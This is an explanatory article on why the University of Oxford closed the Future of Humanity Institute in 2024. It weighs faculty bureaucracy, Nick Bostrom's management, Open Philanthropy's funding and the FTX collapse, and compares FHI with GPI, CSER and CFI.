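Senior staff discussed appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Nick Bostrom stayed in charge of research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university as GovAI had done. They also talked to the Faculty of Physics about moving there, and suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the plan. Many were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, so they kept negotiating with a host that had little reason to hurry. Bostrom told Asterisk that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

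In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to ask for his computer back. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April.

### Why did Oxford close it?

Oxford has said very little. Its statement said that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such consideration. It acknowledged the institute's contribution and said the university expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. Asterisk sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement. According to *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, a report on Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, nobody had made the reasons for the freeze public when the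 institute closed.

Bostrom says the university was slightly more specific in private, telling him that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI.

Nearly all the other evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. The fullest independent account is in Asterisk, a magazine that receives funding from Open Philanthropy and discloses this in the article. The funding is a reason for caution, particularly about how the article describes Open Philanthropy's role, but the article also includes much criticism of Bostrom and an unflattering episode involving Open Philanthropy.

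Sandberg describes FHI's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He says the faculty's rules made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines, or anyone without a conventional academic career. Bostrom thought the faculty's way of working clashed with FHI's. In his caricature, the faculty hired someone to teach ancient philosophy and looked for a replacement 40 years later, whereas FHI kept changing its research plans. He thought that by 2019 or 2020 the faculty was adding rules and procedures "to throw sand into the gears".

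Every former staff member Asterisk interviewed believed the freezes were meant to throttle FHI's work. Several said relations had worsened after Chris Timpson, who declined to be interviewed, became the faculty's chair in 2018. The large Open Philanthropy award arrived that same year and suddenly increased FHI's demands on the faculty, so it is not possible to tell the two effects apart from the staff's recollections. Their agreement about the faculty's motives is also weak evidence, because none of the people who imposed the freezes has explained them.

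FHI could have avoided some of its friction with the faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run the institute in its middle years, thinks Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty was probably the largest cause of the closure. When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly to go through FHI's plans, and found that nearly all of them were possible. Sometimes FHI had to follow a process it had been ignoring, or tell somebody who needed to know. Its failure to do so had made extra work for the administrator. He later gave up part of an Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife with a visa problem at an airport.

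Other complaints were similarly small. The faculty criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges.

Most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's direct experience predates the growth of 2017–2019, and he accepts that by the end the conflict may have been too entrenched for monthly meetings to fix. But Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, later made a similar criticism. He resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom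 called it well-meaning but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

Sandberg concedes much of this. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious missteps several times because it misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. His admission is probably the best evidence that both sides shared the fault, because he is one of the sharpest critics of the faculty.

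In an online discussion of FHI's closure, one commenter passed on gossip that the trouble came largely from the institute's expansion through GovAI and the Research Scholars Programme, which brought in many junior staff. Another participant objected that this was only a small part of the story. Gossip is poor evidence, but it is consistent with Asterisk's account that FHI had become larger than Oxford's philosophy faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Asterisk gives no staff numbers for the faculty.

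FHI's short contracts made more work for the faculty than its size suggests. With 40 people on two- or three-year contracts, 13 to 20 contracts end each year, and the faculty has to process an extension or a new appointment for each post FHI wants to keep. If 40 philosophers each stayed for 40 years, as in Bostrom's caricature, the faculty would make about one appointment a year.

This supports Oxford's claim about capacity, but it explains the 2020 freeze much better than the 2024 closure. By 2024, GovAI had left and FHI was far smaller than at its peak. A faculty worried only about its workload could have relaxed the freeze as that workload fell.

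In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to release an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology, which some FHI staff thought insensitive. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

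Bostrom later asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure. He says the university told him that it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. It could have influenced the decision not to renew contracts, which the faculty announced only months after the investigation ended. A university would also have reasons to prefer an administrative explanation. Even if the denial is accurate, the suspension did harm, because Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI for about seven months. The staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but the university refused to discuss it with them because that was a matter for the director.

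These explanations are compatible. Years of poor relations probably left the faculty with little goodwill towards FHI, and the expansion then gave the faculty much more work on FHI's behalf. It is not known whether the faculty began the freeze to limit that work or to wind FHI down.

### How the donor's money affected the conflict

Open Philanthropy's grants paid for most of the growth, so they contributed to the conflict even though the donor never threatened to withdraw them. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Asterisk reports that this mismatch grew as FHI attracted money with fewer obligations. That money freed FHI from chasing academic grants, but it also changed what FHI could offer the faculty and gave the philosophers less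 reason to put up with the institute.

A donor can also pay to make an institute easier to host. If an administrator costs £60,000 a year, three of them for three years would have cost £540,000, or 4% of the maximum award in 2018. Open Philanthropy's public notice of the award lists research areas and programmes but no support for the faculty's own staff. Extra administrators might not have been enough, since senior philosophers also had to sit on appointment panels, and a grant cannot easily buy more of their time. Funding administrators would still have been a cheap precaution, because the award depended on the faculty's ability to hire.

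FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. According to Asterisk's sources at FHI, this was badly received. The article gives no date and no details of what Open Philanthropy said. The request made sense because the university had more reason to listen to FHI's largest donor than to any other outsider. But the philosophers could just as easily have seen a rich funder bypassing them. FHI would have been less tempted to try this if several donors had given it similar amounts. The approach may have made a compromise harder, but it cannot have started the quarrel, since it was a response to restrictions that FHI already resented.

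Open Philanthropy kept making grants during the freeze. The largest, $3.1m for early-career researchers, went through the University of Oxford. The university must therefore have allowed some exceptions to the ban on fundraising, or agreed to this grant before the ban applied. It is unclear how much of the money FHI could use, since the freeze had stopped it from taking on new research scholars.

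The $400,000 for administration went instead through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, according to Open Philanthropy's undated notice. Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's data, dates the award to November 2021, about a year into the freeze and three months after Cotton-Barratt's resignation. A charity can pay for equipment, services or its own employees without waiting for the faculty, but it cannot create university posts or renew university contracts, and FHI needed those most.

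The payment may have gone through the charity because that was quicker, rather than to get around the freeze. Open Philanthropy later used the same charity to pay £2,065,000 for the operating costs of another Oxford research group, the Global Priorities Institute, and there is no report of a freeze on that institute. The payment did not reduce FHI's reliance on one donor, because Open Philanthropy was also the charity's main funder in 2021–2022.

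Sandberg concludes that "long-term funding and less topically restricted funding is more valuable than big funding". FHI's history supports him on grant size. The faculty could not process £13.4m in three years, and the same sum over ten years would have required slower hiring and fewer short contracts. But longer funding would not have been enough by itself, because an endowment for posts that the faculty refused to fill would also have gone unspent.

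### What did the collapse of FTX cost?

When Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX failed in November 2022, its Future Fund failed too. There is no documented FTX grant to FHI that the collapse cut off. Sandberg does not mention FTX among the institute's major funders.

Asterisk describes a summer when it seemed that every other person at Trajan House was travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few who were reluctant to get involved. When Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed, FHI lost the hopes it had placed in him, and the association with him tarnished the reputations of effective altruism and FHI.

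FTX's collapse probably made little difference to whether FHI could continue at Oxford. The freeze was already two years old, and a large gift from FTX would have met the same obstacles as the unspent money from Open Philanthropy. The collapse might have mattered if FHI had decided to leave the university, since an independent institute would have had to pay for everything Oxford provided, and a second very large donor would have made that less daunting. Staff discussed leaving, but nothing indicates that they had asked FTX to pay for it.

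There is also no public sign that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lost promised money. The timing was awkward for CSER, however, because its second Templeton grant ended in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, when the number of donors interested in its subject had suddenly fallen. The Global Priorities Institute's largest known funder was still supporting it in February 2023, when it gave the institute £2m for operating costs. The institute's departing director later wrote, without giving a figure, that funding had become less freely available. FTX's collapse may have been part of the reason.

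### Four institutes at two universities

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the closest comparison with FHI. It opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. It was part of the same faculty as FHI and had the same main donor.

| Institute | Host | Largest known funder | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Oxford Martin School, then Open Philanthropy | Closed April 2024 |
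| GPI | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Open Philanthropy | Closed July 2025 |
| CSER | Cambridge, now in the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Templeton World Charity Foundation, then a few large gifts | Active |
| CFI | Cambridge, now in the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Leverhulme Trust | Active, with its ten-year grant ending |

GPI began with £2,410,953 from Open Philanthropy over five years, with Nick Beckstead again as the investigator. Good Ventures records another £2,391,333 over four years, awarded in June 2021 according to the notice of the next award. Two more years of general support and later payments for operating costs bring the known total to about £11.3m, excluding an April 2020 award whose size is missing from these notices. The faculty evidently did not freeze an institute just because it received large sums from Open Philanthropy.

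GPI was also easier for academics to recognise. Its *History of GPI* lists many papers in philosophy and economics journals, 20 academic workshops, and a programme that sent young economists to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Asterisk called GPI less zany than FHI and cited it as proof that a comparable institute could survive the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI was still open at the time, but it closed at the end of July 2025.

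GPI's history gives no reason for the closure. If the four-year grant of June 2021 began at once, it would have ended about a month before GPI closed, so GPI may have closed because its money was running out. That would make it a better example than FHI of the danger of relying on a donor. But Open Philanthropy had made further awards since 2021, and the departing director said that GPI had other funders and had never depended on Open Philanthropy as much as the published grants suggested. Her departure, which was for personal reasons, may also have affected the institute's future.

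Cambridge was a more helpful host than Oxford. In November 2023 it placed CSER and CFI in a new institute with teaching posts, around the time Oxford's philosophers decided to let FHI's contracts lapse. The two Cambridge centres had also given established professors far more say than Bostrom allowed his faculty.

Four institutes are too few to separate the effect of the donor from that of the host. The two that closed shared a main donor and a faculty, and the two that survived had neither that donor nor that faculty. The order of events at FHI is clearer evidence, because the faculty stopped the institute's hiring while the donor was still offering money.
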